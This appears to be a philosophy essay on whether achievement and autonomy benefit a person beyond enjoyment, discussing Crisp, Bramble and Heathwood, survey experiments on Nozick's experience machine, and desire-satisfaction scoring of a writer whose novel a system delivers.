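Crisp grants that many people would rank their accomplishments, understanding and autonomy well above their enjoyments. He suspects they do so because they compare themselves only with other people. Writing *War and Peace* looks less impressive compared with creating the universe, as does Einstein's understanding compared with omniscience. If nearly everyone were as clever as Einstein, people might think little of doing physics at his level. If what counts is instead fulfilling one's own potential, Crisp wonders why Mozart achieved so much more than a mouse that excelled by the standards of mice. He thinks enjoyment avoids these difficulties. In his view, pursuing a goal is worth even considerable suffering if the person enjoys achieving it more than she would have enjoyed some other series of experiences.

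These comparisons show that how impressive an achievement looks depends on what one compares it with, not that it fails to benefit the achiever. On Bradford's account, for example, the existence of a greater novelist does not diminish Ruth's achievement. Bradford could also say that Mozart exercised a capacity for rational planning that a mouse largely lacks. Besides, a human being's enjoyment would look just as small beside that of a god who had been blissful forever. Crisp's argument works better against people who value achievement because it sets them apart, as Lee Sedol perhaps did.

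Crisp addresses his next argument to consequentialists and their sympathizers. If a child is drowning, consequentialists care that someone saves her, not who does it. Crisp suggests that they should be equally wary of thinking that a person benefits from being the one who brings something about, rather than from its merely happening. This argument directly concerns the difference between Ruth and Clara, who both have a novel.

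Readers who reject consequentialism can ignore the argument, but even consequentialists need not accept it. They believe people should bring about the best results, which leaves open which results are good. Ruth's having written a novel is part of the result, so a consequentialist who thinks it good for her can count it along with her enjoyment. A theory of wellbeing also has to consider who is involved. Ruth's enjoyment makes her own life better and not Clara's, as hedonists agree.

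Crisp argues that autonomy seems valuable in itself only if people have free will. If earlier causes determine everything P does, he sees no clear reason to call Q less autonomous than P. The alternative is *libertarianism*, here the view that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out. Crisp notes that philosophers disagree about whether libertarianism is coherent, and concludes that the value of autonomy is less secure than people think.

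Many philosophers are *compatibilists*, who believe that people can act freely even if determinism is true. They would reject this argument at the start. Suppose P considers two jobs, prefers one and goes to work there because of her decision. Q has the experience of deciding, but the machine would have played her the next scene in any case. This difference remains even if P's decision had causes from before her birth, so P has autonomy and Q does not. The argument threatens achievement even less, because a climber whose every step has earlier causes still has to climb the mountain.

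### A life without enjoyment

Crisp's final reply tests achievement and autonomy by isolating them from everything else. Consequentialists often test supposed goods this way. To find out whether punishing criminals is good in itself, for example, they imagine a punishment that benefits nobody. Crisp imagines R, who has both achievement and autonomy but takes no pleasure in either. He doubts that her life has any value for her. He adds that R could hardly care about her own wellbeing, because caring about something involves feeling enjoyment or suffering at how it fares.

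R's life sounds bleak, as we should expect on any theory, because it has none of the enjoyment that everyone agrees is good. A more revealing comparison is with a woman who feels as little as R and spends her life staring at a wall. Anyone who thinks R is even slightly better off than this woman has rejected hedonism. Bradford would presumably judge R better off, since R exercises her will and reason and the other woman hardly uses hers.

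Suppose, however, that Crisp is right and R's life has no value for her. It follows that achievement does not benefit a person unless she enjoys something. It does not follow that the enjoyment is the whole of the benefit. A car without fuel goes nowhere, but the engine still contributes to the journey. A *mixed theory* could hold that enjoyment is good for a person and that an achievement is an additional benefit to her, but only if she enjoys it. The three theories then give these verdicts:

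| Theory | P: achieves and enjoys it | Q: has the same experiences without achieving | R: achieves without enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Well off | As well off as P | No benefit |
| Mixed theory | Well off | Worse off than P | No benefit |
| Objective list with enjoyment and achievement | Well off | Worse off than P | Some benefit |

Hedonists and mixed theorists agree about R, so her life cannot support one theory over the other. They disagree about Q, and Crisp himself expects most people to find the hedonist conclusion about Q hard to accept.

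Crisp considers a theory of this kind when discussing the pleasure of reading Jane Austen. He asks why appreciating her prose can't add to a person's wellbeing on its own if it adds something alongside enjoyment. A mixed theorist can answer that some things are valuable only in combination. The 2003 draft depends on such a combination. It analyzes pleasure as an experience together with a desire for it, and Crisp uses G. E. Moore's idea of an "organic whole" to explain how the two together can be valuable in themselves. On that account, an unwanted experience does no good, and neither does getting something one wants that is not an experience. Since Crisp accepts this combination, he is not in a strong position to dismiss the mixed theorist's.

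The published version avoids this problem, since a feeling tone belongs to the experience itself. But in his review of Crisp's *Reasons and the Good*, Heathwood criticizes the book's similar account. The sound of fingernails on a chalkboard is horrible to some people and doesn't bother others, and it is hard to believe that one group is mistaken about how unpleasant the sound is. Heathwood also describes a professional wine taster who no longer enjoys wine after the hundredth taste but can still classify it correctly. If her enjoyment were part of the taste, losing it should have made the wine taste different. Such cases suggest that whether an experience is enjoyable depends on a person's attitude to it, as Crisp had said in the draft.

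### Enjoyment without achievement

Crisp himself also supplies an example that isolates enjoyment. A soul waiting to be born can choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be successful and cheerful and die at 77, and the life of an oyster. The oyster will feel only a mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath, but its life can last as long as the soul wants. If only enjoyment counts, it seems a long enough oyster life must be better than Haydn's.

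Crisp replies that Haydn's life may contain more enjoyment however long the oyster lives. He imagines a woman who has drunk a glass of cold lemonade and read *Pride and Prejudice*. She judges that she could never enjoy lemonade as much as she enjoyed the novel, however long she spent drinking it. Heathwood finds it almost inconceivable that enjoyment works this way. Crisp's view seems to imply that all the great meals and massages anyone has ever had contain less enjoyment than Heathwood will get the next time he hears someone quote Mark Twain. Heathwood thinks the woman must mean that the novel was better or more important to her. If so, people who choose Haydn's life care about something besides the amount of enjoyment in it.

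The 2003 draft then considers an angel who changes the soul's desires so that it would want the oyster's pleasures very strongly. Crisp says a hedonist must accept that the oyster life could then be better for that soul. He suggests that people resist this conclusion partly because their own strong preference for a life like Haydn's influences their judgment.

Bramble offers hedonists a different reply. He argues that a pleasure adds nothing in itself to a person's lifetime wellbeing if it merely repeats one she has already had. Bodily pleasures soon become repetitive, but each friendship, subject or great novel can bring a new kind of pleasure. An oyster would therefore gain almost nothing from its extra centuries. Bramble's view also helps answer Heathwood's objection that people would find even thousands of years of enjoying the same witty line from Austen less appealing than Haydn's 77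 years.

This version of hedonism gives Ruth a good reason to write, because four years of work on a novel will bring pleasures she has not had before. But it does not make achievement necessary, since Clara could find as much variety in reading, travel and friendship. Bramble also has to say that if someone enjoys her morning coffee in exactly the same way every day, each new cup adds nothing in itself to her wellbeing. The coffee may refresh her and help her reach new pleasures, but many people will think that enjoying it is good for her on its own.

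### Whether a benefit must affect experience

Bramble finds most arguments for hedonism unconvincing and relies on the *experience requirement*. In his version, something can benefit or harm a person only if it affects how her experiences feel. If this is true, P and Q must be equally well off. It would also rule out the mixed theory. Bramble imagines someone who has both pleasure and fame, then loses the fame without finding out. A theory that counts enjoyed fame as an extra benefit implies that the loss harms him, though his experiences are unchanged.

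There is a weaker requirement that the mixed theory meets, namely that a benefit must always include some experience. P's achievement satisfies this because she enjoys it. Someone who is struck by the emptiness of R's life may be drawn only to the weaker claim, so Bramble needs an argument for the stronger one. He gives this:

(1) If something could benefit a person without affecting her experiences, it could do so after her death.

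(2) Nothing can benefit a person after her death.

(3) Therefore, nothing can benefit a person without affecting her experiences.

In support of (2), Bramble describes Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson, whose lives included loneliness, illness and the knowledge that hardly anyone appreciated their work. Both became enormously famous after they died, yet their lives still seem to have been unfortunate. In support of (1), he challenges his opponents to explain why a person must be alive to receive a benefit that does not depend on her experiences.

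Some philosophers reject (2), and Bramble admits that his examples don't settle the matter. Posthumous success might have made van Gogh's life slightly better while leaving it very sad overall. But Bramble can think of no principled reason why such benefits would always be slight.

Premise (1) is more doubtful when the benefit is a self-authored good. Dead people can neither achieve anything nor make choices, so defenders of these goods can answer Bramble's challenge easily. Van Gogh's fame was largely the work of other people, but he painted the pictures himself, and if achieving something is good for a person, painting them was good for him while he was alive. Bramble's argument is therefore stronger against the view that fame or satisfied desires benefit people than against the view that achievement does. The defenders' answer works less well when success comes late, as when a scientist's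 theory is confirmed only after her death.

Even if benefits must affect experience, hedonism requires the further claim that the relevant effects are on pleasure and pain. Bramble takes this for granted. Hawkins discusses an example from James Griffin that suggests otherwise. During his last illness, Sigmund Freud preferred thinking in torment to taking medication that would dull his thoughts. If that choice was good for him, clear thinking may be a valuable kind of experience even when it is not pleasant. R might then gain something from her work, since she presumably experiences thinking hard about it.

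The experience requirement also limits what hedonists can say about pleasure. On a desire-based account, a neutral experience could become pleasant because the person began to want it. Her wellbeing would then rise without any change in how her experiences feel, which violates the requirement. Bramble therefore thinks hedonists should treat pleasure as a felt quality. His argument fits Crisp's published paper but not the 2003 draft.

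Bramble also suggests that Nozick's machine seems so bad because it might be unable to provide the full pleasures of love. People who do not really love someone get small things wrong over the years, even if they try hard, and a machine might do the same. He points out that many people would happily enter a shared machine with their friends and families. If he is right that losing other people is what most people mind, much of their horror at the machine does not apply to Clara, who still has the people she loves.

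Another argument relies on the *resonance requirement*, the claim that nothing can be good for a person unless it appeals to her in some way. It is difficult to see how an achievement could benefit someone who cares nothing for it, and R's life is troubling for a similar reason. Hedonists face the same difficulty, however, because some people care nothing for pleasure. Bramble responds by rejecting the requirement. He imagines a grumpy old man in 1964 who despises the Beatles and is horrified to find himself enjoying "Please Please Me". Bramble thinks the pleasure is still good for him in one way. But if something can be good for a person who does not want it, hedonists cannot argue against achievement on the ground that some people have no interest in it.

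In a July conference talk, Andrew Moore (2026) assessed the arguments for hedonism from the experience and resonance requirements, and how they depend on whether pleasure is a feeling or an attitude. *A Hedonic Subjectivism* (2025) gives pleasure a central place without making it the only good. On this theory, whatever a person takes pleasure in is good for her. Ruth's having written a novel is good for her because she takes pleasure in it, while R gets no such benefit from hers. Q takes pleasure in having written a novel that she never wrote, so she seems to lack a good that P has. Clara can take pleasure in her book's existence, her friends and much else, which makes them good for her, but having written the book cannot be one of these goods.

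## What experiments on the experience machine show

The usual evidence that people value doing things, and not only the feeling of doing them, is that they refuse to plug into Nozick's experience machine. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) sets out the reasoning in steps. The vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality to the machine, even when they set aside their responsibilities to others. The best explanation is that reality matters to them in itself, and the best explanation of that is that reality is good for people in itself. Surveys can test directly whether most people refuse and, by changing details of the story, why they do, but they can't settle whether people are right to care about reality.

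Even if Bramble is correct that Nozick relied on an intuition about which life is best, not on what people would choose, the surveys still matter. An intuition that comes from a fear of being wired to a machine or a preference for the familiar is poor evidence about wellbeing.

### How many people refuse

For *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers surveyed students in four first-year university classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student read one of seven stories, and 66 of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 version (84%) preferred reality. *Nozick's Experience Machine* (2018), by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, used a shorter version, and 71% of participants refused the machine. For *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers surveyed 140 American adults online with a tidier story set in 2062, and 58% refused. That story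 also promised freedom from illness and disability, and the participants were not students, so it is hard to say why fewer people refused.

Weijers asked the students to explain their answers. By his count, 34% of those who refused Nozick's machine ignored one of the story's assumptions, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 10% called it scary or unnatural, which he attributed to overactive imagination. Lorenzo Buscicchi, who reviews this research in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds that explanation unfair, because the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing. About 9% said that coming out every two years would be depressing, a reason a hedonist could give.

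Philosophers seem no better than lay people at imagining the machine correctly. Löhr (2019), in *The Experience Machine and the Expertise Defense*, found such failures in 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the lay people who did. The philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent across versions of the story. Still, more than half of the refusals remain if we discard every student whom Weijers suspected of imagining the machine wrongly.

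### Starting inside the machine

*Status quo bias* is an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes research in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey. Only about 10% accepted an offer to swap, although random assignment should have given many of them the reward they liked less. Entering Nozick's machine means giving up one's whole present life, so this bias could lead people to refuse even if they cared only about enjoyment.

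In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested reversing the thought experiment by asking people whether they would leave the machine if they were already in it. If people care about reality, they should want it whether they start outside the machine or inside. If they are reluctant to enter and equally reluctant to leave, they are probably attached to the life they already have. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord later named this kind of check the *reversal test*.

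De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, tried it on undergraduates. In his story, which the McConnell Center's *A response to experience machine* (2022) quotes, the doorbell rings on a Saturday morning. A tall man in sunglasses, Mr. Smith, explains that neurophysiologists have plugged the reader's brain into an experience machine by mistake, and that nothing she has experienced so far was real. She can stay connected or go back to reality. Three groups of 24 students read different accounts of the life outside, and The Chronicle of Higher Education reported how many in each group would leave:

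- 54% of those who learned nothing about their real life
- 13% of those who learned that they were in a maximum security prison
- 50% of those who learned that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco

De Brigard concluded that people are averse to abandoning the life they have had so far, whether virtual or real, and that this explains why they refuse Nozick's machine. When another version of his story said that life outside was not at all like the life the reader had known, 59% chose to stay. His chapter *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) returns to the reversed story, adds risk aversion as an explanation, and cites people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

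The figures are less damaging to Nozick than they may look. Buscicchi contrasts the large majority who refuse to enter the machine with the 13% who would leave it, but those 13% would be leaving for prison. The fairer comparison is with the 54% who would leave when told nothing about the life outside. De Brigard did not give Nozick's original story to the same students, so differences between the samples may explain some of the drop from 84%. The groups were also tiny, and the Monaco and neutral results differ by only one student.

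In the neutral group, 13 of the 24 students would have left the machine, giving up everything they knew for a life they knew nothing about. If status quo bias inclined people to stay, these students must also have had a strong motive to leave. That motive may have been a concern for reality, or just curiosity, which Hawkins says people can have whether or not knowing is good for them.

### Choosing for a stranger

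Reversing the story does not remove status quo bias, because it now favors the machine. In his 2014 paper, Weijers tried to cancel the bias by changing Nozick's story in stages. When he cut down on distracting details but still asked students about their own lives, acceptance rose by 16 percentage points. It rose by another 12 when he asked them to choose for a stranger, and by 12 more when the stranger was equally used to both kinds of life.

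In the final version, a stranger called Boris has found out that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must choose one for good, and afterwards he will forget the choice and believe that he is in reality. Weijers told the students to ignore the effects on Boris's family and society, and asked what would be best for Boris himself. Of the 77 students who read this version, 54.5% chose the machine.

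Choosing for someone else may reduce bias, but it may also change what people take into account. A painter who skips lunch to finish a canvas will still offer lunch to a guest. Similarly, a student might want a life of real accomplishment for herself and still think it presumptuous to choose one for Boris if he would lose most of his enjoyment. This could also explain why, as Löhr notes, some people who reject the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it permanently.

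The result counts against the claim that nearly everybody puts reality first. It doesn't clearly support hedonism either, because hedonism implies that Boris should take the vastly more enjoyable life, and almost half the students disagreed. Weijers concludes that his scenario provides no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experiences matter.

### Relationships and the limits of surveys

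A person who leaves De Brigard's machine also loses everyone she knows. Basil Smith argued in *Can We Test the Experience Machine?* (2011) that this loss might explain the reluctance to leave, and that wanting to keep one's relationships can be rational. He surveyed a more varied group of people in two countries. When he stressed that they would have to start a new life in reality, 71% chose to stay in the machine. He also wrote a version in which the people in the reader's life are recreated outside the machine, so that she loses nobody. Weijers accepts, based on Smith's results, that lost relationships may have made status quo bias look larger than it is, but he thinks a noticeable bias remains.

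If Smith is right, his explanation may help the hedonist. The friends inside the machine do not exist, so someone who stays for their sake is choosing the experience of friendship over the chance to have real friends. Weijers made this point in his 2013 paper, about a similar story of his own.

In his 2018 survey, Weijers tested the effect of relationships directly by asking a separate group of 101 people to imagine that all their family and friends had gone into machines of their own and could no longer be contacted. Of these, 68% would accept a place in the machine, compared with 42% of those who read the basic story. Weijers takes the increase to show that reality is much less attractive without existing relationships. But the new story also makes reality lonelier, while the machine still supplies the experience of having friends around, so a hedonist would also predict the increase. Either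 way, the result fits Bramble's suggestion that much of what people mind about the machine is losing other people.

Smith also doubts that surveys can settle the matter. He argues that someone ticking a box in a lecture hall cannot take on the state of mind of a person who really faces such a choice. Buscicchi replies that this distance is an advantage, because a calm reader is likely to judge more reasonably than a frightened one. That seems right if the question is which life is better, but not if the question is what people would actually do. And if students cannot imagine a lifetime in the tank well enough for their answers to count, it is hard to see why a philosopher's reaction should count for more.

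### Weighing enjoyment against reality

Boris's machine offers him far more enjoyment than reality does. A reader can therefore choose it for him and still believe that reality is good for him in itself, if she thinks the extra enjoyment is worth more. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, thinks many people hold this view, and finds support for it in De Brigard's results. 87% would stay in the machine to avoid prison, but only 50% would stay if the alternative was a rich artist's life, as we would expect if people weigh reality against enjoyment. But this theory does not easily explain why students promised a fortune in Monaco were no more likely to leave than those in De Brigard's neutral group.

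Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, argues more generally that these answers are calculations about benefits and trade-offs, not reports of what people find valuable in itself. That would explain why they change so much when the story does. He also objects that the studies offered only two options, so participants could not say that they did not know or that the choice was very close.

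Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people online through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. This time 73 (90%) chose the real life. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box by accident or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The story resembles Crisp's comparison of P with Q, and the answers confirm his guess that most people would recoil from calling those two lives equally good.

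However, Rowland did not let people answer that the lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. Buscicchi thinks this mistake severely undermines the study. Rowland had anticipated the complaint and looked at the written explanations. Only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference, and most explained that reality matters in itself. Indifferent people should also have split roughly evenly between the two boxes.

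Weijers and Nicholls raise a different difficulty, which they call the *freebie problem*. If two lives are equally pleasant but only one has contact with reality, choosing that one sacrifices no pleasure. Nobody should be completely certain that only experiences matter, so even a convinced hedonist has reason to choose the real life. The same kind of comparison works against other theories. Suppose two people have satisfied their desires equally, but one has been happy all her life and the other miserable. Someone who believes that only satisfied desires benefit a person would still be foolish to pick the miserable life.

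Rowland's written explanations suggest that most people had reasons beyond caution. But because of the freebie problem, the 90% figure doesn't support the premise that the benefit is large. People will choose something they think is worth very little if they give up nothing to get it. Weijers and Nicholls propose asking people to rate two lives from 1 to 10, one very pleasant and spent entirely in a machine, the other real but only slightly pleasant. Ratings would allow ties and show how much better people think one life is than the other.

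### Pills and pure pleasure

Hindriks and Douven also replaced the machine with pills. Their *experience pill* makes a person feel much better without changing how she perceives the world, and 53% of participants would take it, compared with the 29% who accepted the machine. Their *functioning pill* improves what a person can do, and 89% would take that.

Buscicchi objects that the experience pill tests something different from the experience machine. Someone who takes the pill stays in the real world, so people who decline it are not doing so to stay in touch with reality. They may want their feelings to fit their circumstances. This difference makes the result more useful for understanding self-authored goods, because a novelist on the pill still writes her own book and has real readers. Almost half the participants turned the pill down anyway, so some of the people who refuse the machine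 may also be objecting to artificial happiness rather than to losing anything they would have done.

The popularity of the functioning pill, which resembles a mild version of Nozick's transformation machine, fits the idea that people want to do things themselves and do them well. But better abilities help with nearly everything, including having a good time, so a hedonist would probably take the pill too.

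At the other extreme, Kelly Inglis (2021), in *The Universal Pure Pleasure Machine*, asked participants at a Chinese university about a world in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that provides a constant high, like that of heroin, but no simulated life. Only 5.3% called this a good future that we should want to achieve. Inglis counts the result against hedonism. Buscicchi suspects that a question about everyone's future invites moral judgments, and that some participants may have imagined the bliss as boring or disgusting. Inglis's machine also takes away so much that we cannot tell from the answers which loss participants minded most.

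### Reality and agency

The machines in the other studies have a similar defect. A person in the tank loses contact with the real world, and she also stops doing things, since she only seems to write, decide and make friends. Anyone who refuses may be objecting to either loss, but Clara suffers only the second. The table sets the main results beside the case that would match hers:

| What people considered | Contact with the real world | Doing things oneself | Share who chose it |
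|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's machine, for oneself | Lost | Lost | 16% |
| Machine for Boris, more enjoyable than reality | Lost | Lost | 55% |
| Machine for Boris, as enjoyable as reality | Lost | Lost | 10% |
| Experience pill | Kept | Kept | 53% |
| Functioning pill | Kept | Kept | 89% |
| Result machine | Kept | Lost | No figure |

A change of wording in Weijers's surveys comes closest to separating the loss of agency from the loss of the real world. In 2011 he told students that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions" and strove for their goals, and 75 of 124 (60%) thought Boris should connect. In 2012 he told different students that it only felt like making autonomous decisions, "although you didn't really do these things", and acceptance was 54.5%. Agency may therefore matter a little, but the groups were not the same, and with samples of this size a gap of six points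 could easily be due to chance. Boris would also have lost the real world in both versions, so even a reliable difference would not show how people feel about losing agency alone.

None of these studies tested Nozick's result machine, and Buscicchi's review does not mention any that did. *An Intentionalist Refutation of the "Experience Machine" Debate* (Agheli 2020) groups the experience, transformation and result machines together and attributes to Nozick the claim that the vast majority of people would decline to use them, which is still only a prediction for the result machine.

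Researchers could easily test this. They could describe Ruth and Clara, make their novels equally good and their lives equally enjoyable, say that both women know who wrote each novel, and ask people to rate each life from 1 to 10. To check for status quo bias, they could set the same story in a society where machines have always written the novels. They could then make Clara's life more and more enjoyable until people rated it as highly as Ruth's. The extra enjoyment needed would show how much people value having written the book oneself.

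## Whether satisfied desires need the person's own effort

On the desire-satisfaction theory, goods that people must achieve themselves matter exactly as much as people want them. If Clara wants to write a novel herself, being given a finished one leaves that desire unmet, however content she feels. Hedonism, by contrast, values an achievement only for the contented feeling it brings.

### Clara's three desires

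*The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood 2005) sets out a simple version of the theory, in which a person's wellbeing is a sum. Each satisfied desire adds an amount equal to its strength, and each frustrated desire subtracts an amount equal to its strength. Only desires for things wanted for their own sake count, so someone who turns on a CD player just to hear the Pixies benefits from hearing the band but gets no additional benefit from the switch working. She must also still want the thing when she gets it.

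Suppose Clara wants the novel to exist (weight 4), to write it herself (6) and to enjoy her days (5), and that she would enjoy her days equally whether or not she wrote. Her score depends on what the system does:

| What happens | Satisfied | Frustrated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara writes the novel | 4 + 6 + 5 | 0 | 15 |
| The system delivers it | 4 + 5 | 6 | 3 |
| The system removes her wish to write, then delivers it | 4 + 5 | 0 | 9 |
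| The system replaces that wish with an equally strong wish for delivery, then delivers it | 4 + 6 + 5 | 0 | 15 |

Delivery lowers Clara's score by 12 points, twice the weight of her wish to write, because she loses a satisfaction and gains a frustration. If that wish had a weight of only 1, she would score 10 by writing the book and 8 by having it delivered. Her other desires can also outweigh her wish to write, since authorship has no special status in the theory. Suppose delivery freed her to sail around the world, which she wants with a weight of 7 and could not otherwise do. She would then score 10 with the voyage and the delivered book, compared with 8 if she stayed home and wrote.

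Nobody can measure desires this precisely, and the example also ignores how desires change over time. On Heathwood's version, a desire counts for as long as a person has it, so if Clara stops caring about authorship a month after the delivery, her frustration ends then. Sidgwick complained that the things people most want often turn to "dust and ashes" once they have them. If Ruth no longer cares about having written a novel on the day she finishes, then finishing it adds nothing to her wellbeing on this theory, though on Bradford's account she would still have her achievement.

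### Satisfying desires and creating satisfied ones

In the last two rows of the table, the system changes what Clara wants. John Rawls objected that anyone who relies on a desire-based theory of value must be ready to abandon attachments and loyalties whenever this promises more satisfaction overall. An optimizer would have every reason to change Clara's desires in this way, because a wish for delivery is easy to satisfy. If the system gave that wish a weight of 20 instead of 6, she would score 29, nearly double what she could get by writing.

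Brian Barry replied to Rawls in 1989 that desire theorists need not accept this. He compared them to people who favor making others happy but are neutral about creating additional happy people. Similarly, they can favor giving people what they already want without thinking it good to create new desires and satisfy those. If only Clara's original desires count, each of the three deliveries scores 3, because she originally wanted to write the book and did not.

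Much can be said for Barry's view. Christoph Fehige asks whether we would do Kate a favor by painting the tree nearest the Sydney Opera House red and giving her a pill that makes her wish it were red. It seems we would not. Changing a person's desires to fit the world can also look like cheating, much like rearranging the facts to make one's beliefs true. And Clara may now find the prospect of wanting only deliveries alien, even if she would be perfectly satisfied afterwards.

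But people do seem to benefit from some new desires. Someone who introduces a friend to a dish or hobby that she comes to love has benefited her. A teenager with no thoughts about middle age would lose a great deal by dying young, including the satisfaction of many desires he does not have yet, which makes up much of the loss. The life of a person who cares about hardly anything also seems to lack something, even if she gets the little she wants.

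Barry's view is also hard to turn into a workable theory. Once Clara has the new wish, satisfying it is surely good for her. Suppose a neighbor learns that she will wake up tomorrow longing to have a novel delivered, and he can place the order tonight. He seems to be helping her if he does, although she doesn't have the wish yet. A theory that ignores all future desires cannot explain this, or why a young woman who doesn't care about her old age would benefit from saving for it.

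Fehige's solution is to count frustrated desires against a person and give no credit for satisfied ones. Creating a desire then makes the person worse off until it is satisfied, and satisfying it only undoes that loss. Replacing Clara's wish therefore gains her nothing, as Barry wanted, but neither does writing the novel. She scores 0 if she writes it, −6 if the system simply delivers it, and 0 if the system removes her wish first. The view also implies that a life in which every desire is satisfied is no better for a person than never having been born.

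Alternatively, the answer could depend on who is asking. The system, which can decide whether Clara gets the new wish, would have to ignore it, while the neighbor, who has no say, could count it. This gives plausible advice to both of them. The drawback is that two people who know all the same facts about Clara's life could disagree about how well it is going and both be right.

Dale Dorsey considers an athlete whose Olympic ambitions will have mixed success. A pill would make him want only to be competent at shuffleboard, which he could easily manage. Dorsey accepts that the pill would give the athlete a higher wellbeing score but denies that he has a self-interested reason to take it, and says that being content with shuffleboard would be a "terrible tragedy". Many readers will agree, but they presumably think the pill would make the athlete worse off, which is a reason to doubt the score.

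A desire theorist could say instead that Clara's wellbeing does rise when the system replaces her wish, but that the system still wrongs her by failing to respect her choices. This seems to explain much of why the case is disturbing, since it would be far less disturbing if she had asked for the change. But we would then have to weigh respect for her choices against any wellbeing she would gain, and a large enough gain might outweigh it.

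### Engineered and adaptive desires

The trouble with Clara's new wish may be its origin. Heathwood imagines watching late-night infomercials until he wants nothing more than a Flowbee Vacuum Haircut System. If he is still delighted with the Flowbee once he has it, and could afford it, he thinks it would be paternalistic to deny that he is better off. He answers the objection that satisfying such a desire does him no good by saying that buyers usually lose interest once the gadget arrives, in which case the theory already gives them no benefit, and that many also regret the expense.

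Some people will say that he does not "really" want the gadget. Heathwood thinks this can only mean that the desire conflicts with many of his other desires. By that test, Clara's new wish may be inauthentic at first, because she may still want to be a novelist, to impress her old teacher and to owe nothing to machines. Satisfying the new wish would then frustrate those desires and lower her total. But a thorough optimizer could change those desires too, and once they all fitted together, Heathwood could no longer object that they were inauthentic.

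Clara's desires could also change without anyone tampering with them. *Adaptive preferences* are preferences that people form in response to limits on their options. If the system writes as well as she does, she may gradually stop wanting to write, as Lee Sedol lost some of his will to compete at Go. Her score would then be 9. But dismissing all adaptive preferences would be a mistake. A runner who gives up on the Olympics at 35 and comes to love coaching has adapted to his limits, and it is hard to believe that coaching doesn't benefit him.

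Refusing to count desires with a bad history would not stop the system from raising Clara's score by removing her wish to write. If we ignore the implanted wish, she scores 9, just as she did when the system removed the old wish and put nothing in its place. Her score would return to 3 only if we also counted the wish she no longer has. Heathwood's version excludes that wish because it requires people to want things at the time they get them. Without that requirement, we could count it, but we would then have to explain why a woman of 50 isn't worse off for never having become the ballerina she wanted to be at six.

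### Informed desires, whole-life desires and genuine attraction

Many desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if she were fully informed. This restriction might help Clara or hurt her, since with more information she might discover that writing would absorb her more than anything else she could do, or that she would hate the solitude. It also doesn't protect her against the system. Her informed present self would presumably reject the new wish, but after the change an informed Clara might well keep it, since nothing about a delivered book need disappoint her. Heathwood doubts that the restriction is needed. A thirsty man who drinks from a polluted river gets something he wants, but the illness frustrates so many of his other desires that he is worse off for drinking, even if his uninformed desires count too.

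Parfit preferred to count only *global* desires, which are about a person's life as a whole or a large part of it. He imagined giving someone a drug that has no pleasant effects but makes her wake every morning with a strong desire for another dose, which she can always satisfy. Adding up all her satisfied desires implies that he has done her a favor, but considering her life as a whole, she would rather not be an addict.

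Wanting to be a person who writes novels is plausibly a global desire, and so is wanting an enjoyable life. Wanting one particular book to exist may not be. On those assumptions, Clara scores 11 if she writes and −1 if the system delivers. The restriction gives less weight to small acts of independence. A man who likes to fix his own bicycle gains nothing from doing so unless it is part of how he wants to live overall. Global desires can also conflict with a person's own good. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, describes someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto himself to save five workers. He gets the outcome he most prefers, but he has plainly not done what was best for him.

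Heathwood's own proposal relies on two meanings of the word "want". He takes an example from Justin Gosling, who longs to go for a walk but goes with a sinking heart to sit with a depressed acquaintance. In one sense Gosling wanted to make the visit, because he freely chose it. In another sense he did not, because nothing about it appealed to him. Heathwood argues that only desires in the second sense, which he calls genuine attraction, affect wellbeing. On this view, the addict benefits from the daily dose only if the drug appeals to her. If it does, Heathwood thinks Parfit has done something more like introducing her to a new food.

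This matters for achievement because people pursue it for many reasons. If Clara wants to write mainly because she thinks a serious person should, and the prospect doesn't attract her, her 6 disappears. Writing and delivery then both score 9. The test also affects how we judge the work. Heathwood discusses a smoker who spends a month resisting cigarettes. He does what he has resolved to do at every moment, but the month is bad because he is attracted to smoking rather than to resisting it. A writer may have many months like that, forcing herself to write while longing to be in the garden. Some writers are strongly attracted to having written a book but hardly at all to writing one. Their desire still requires them to do the writing, but the years of work may be bad for them.

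Heathwood also considers a being that plays excellent chess and tries to win, but finds nothing appealing and does not mind losing. He concludes that winning does it no good. He would presumably say the same about R, Crisp's woman who achieves a great deal without any enjoyment or suffering, if nothing she does appeals to her. However, his theory makes it harder to estimate how strongly people want to do things for themselves, since they often choose things that do not attract them. For example, someone who gets up early every day to write before work may do so because she loves working on her novel or because she is afraid of her publisher.

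The scores below assume that Clara's new wish is a genuine attraction, and that it concerns her life as a whole:

| Desires that count | Clara writes | Delivery | Wish removed, then delivery | Wish replaced, then delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 15 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| Only those she started with | 15 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only frustrated ones | 0 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| All except implanted ones | 15 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
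| Only whole-life ones | 11 | −1 | 5 | 11 |
| Only genuine attractions, when writing does not appeal to her | 9 | 9 | 9 | 15 |

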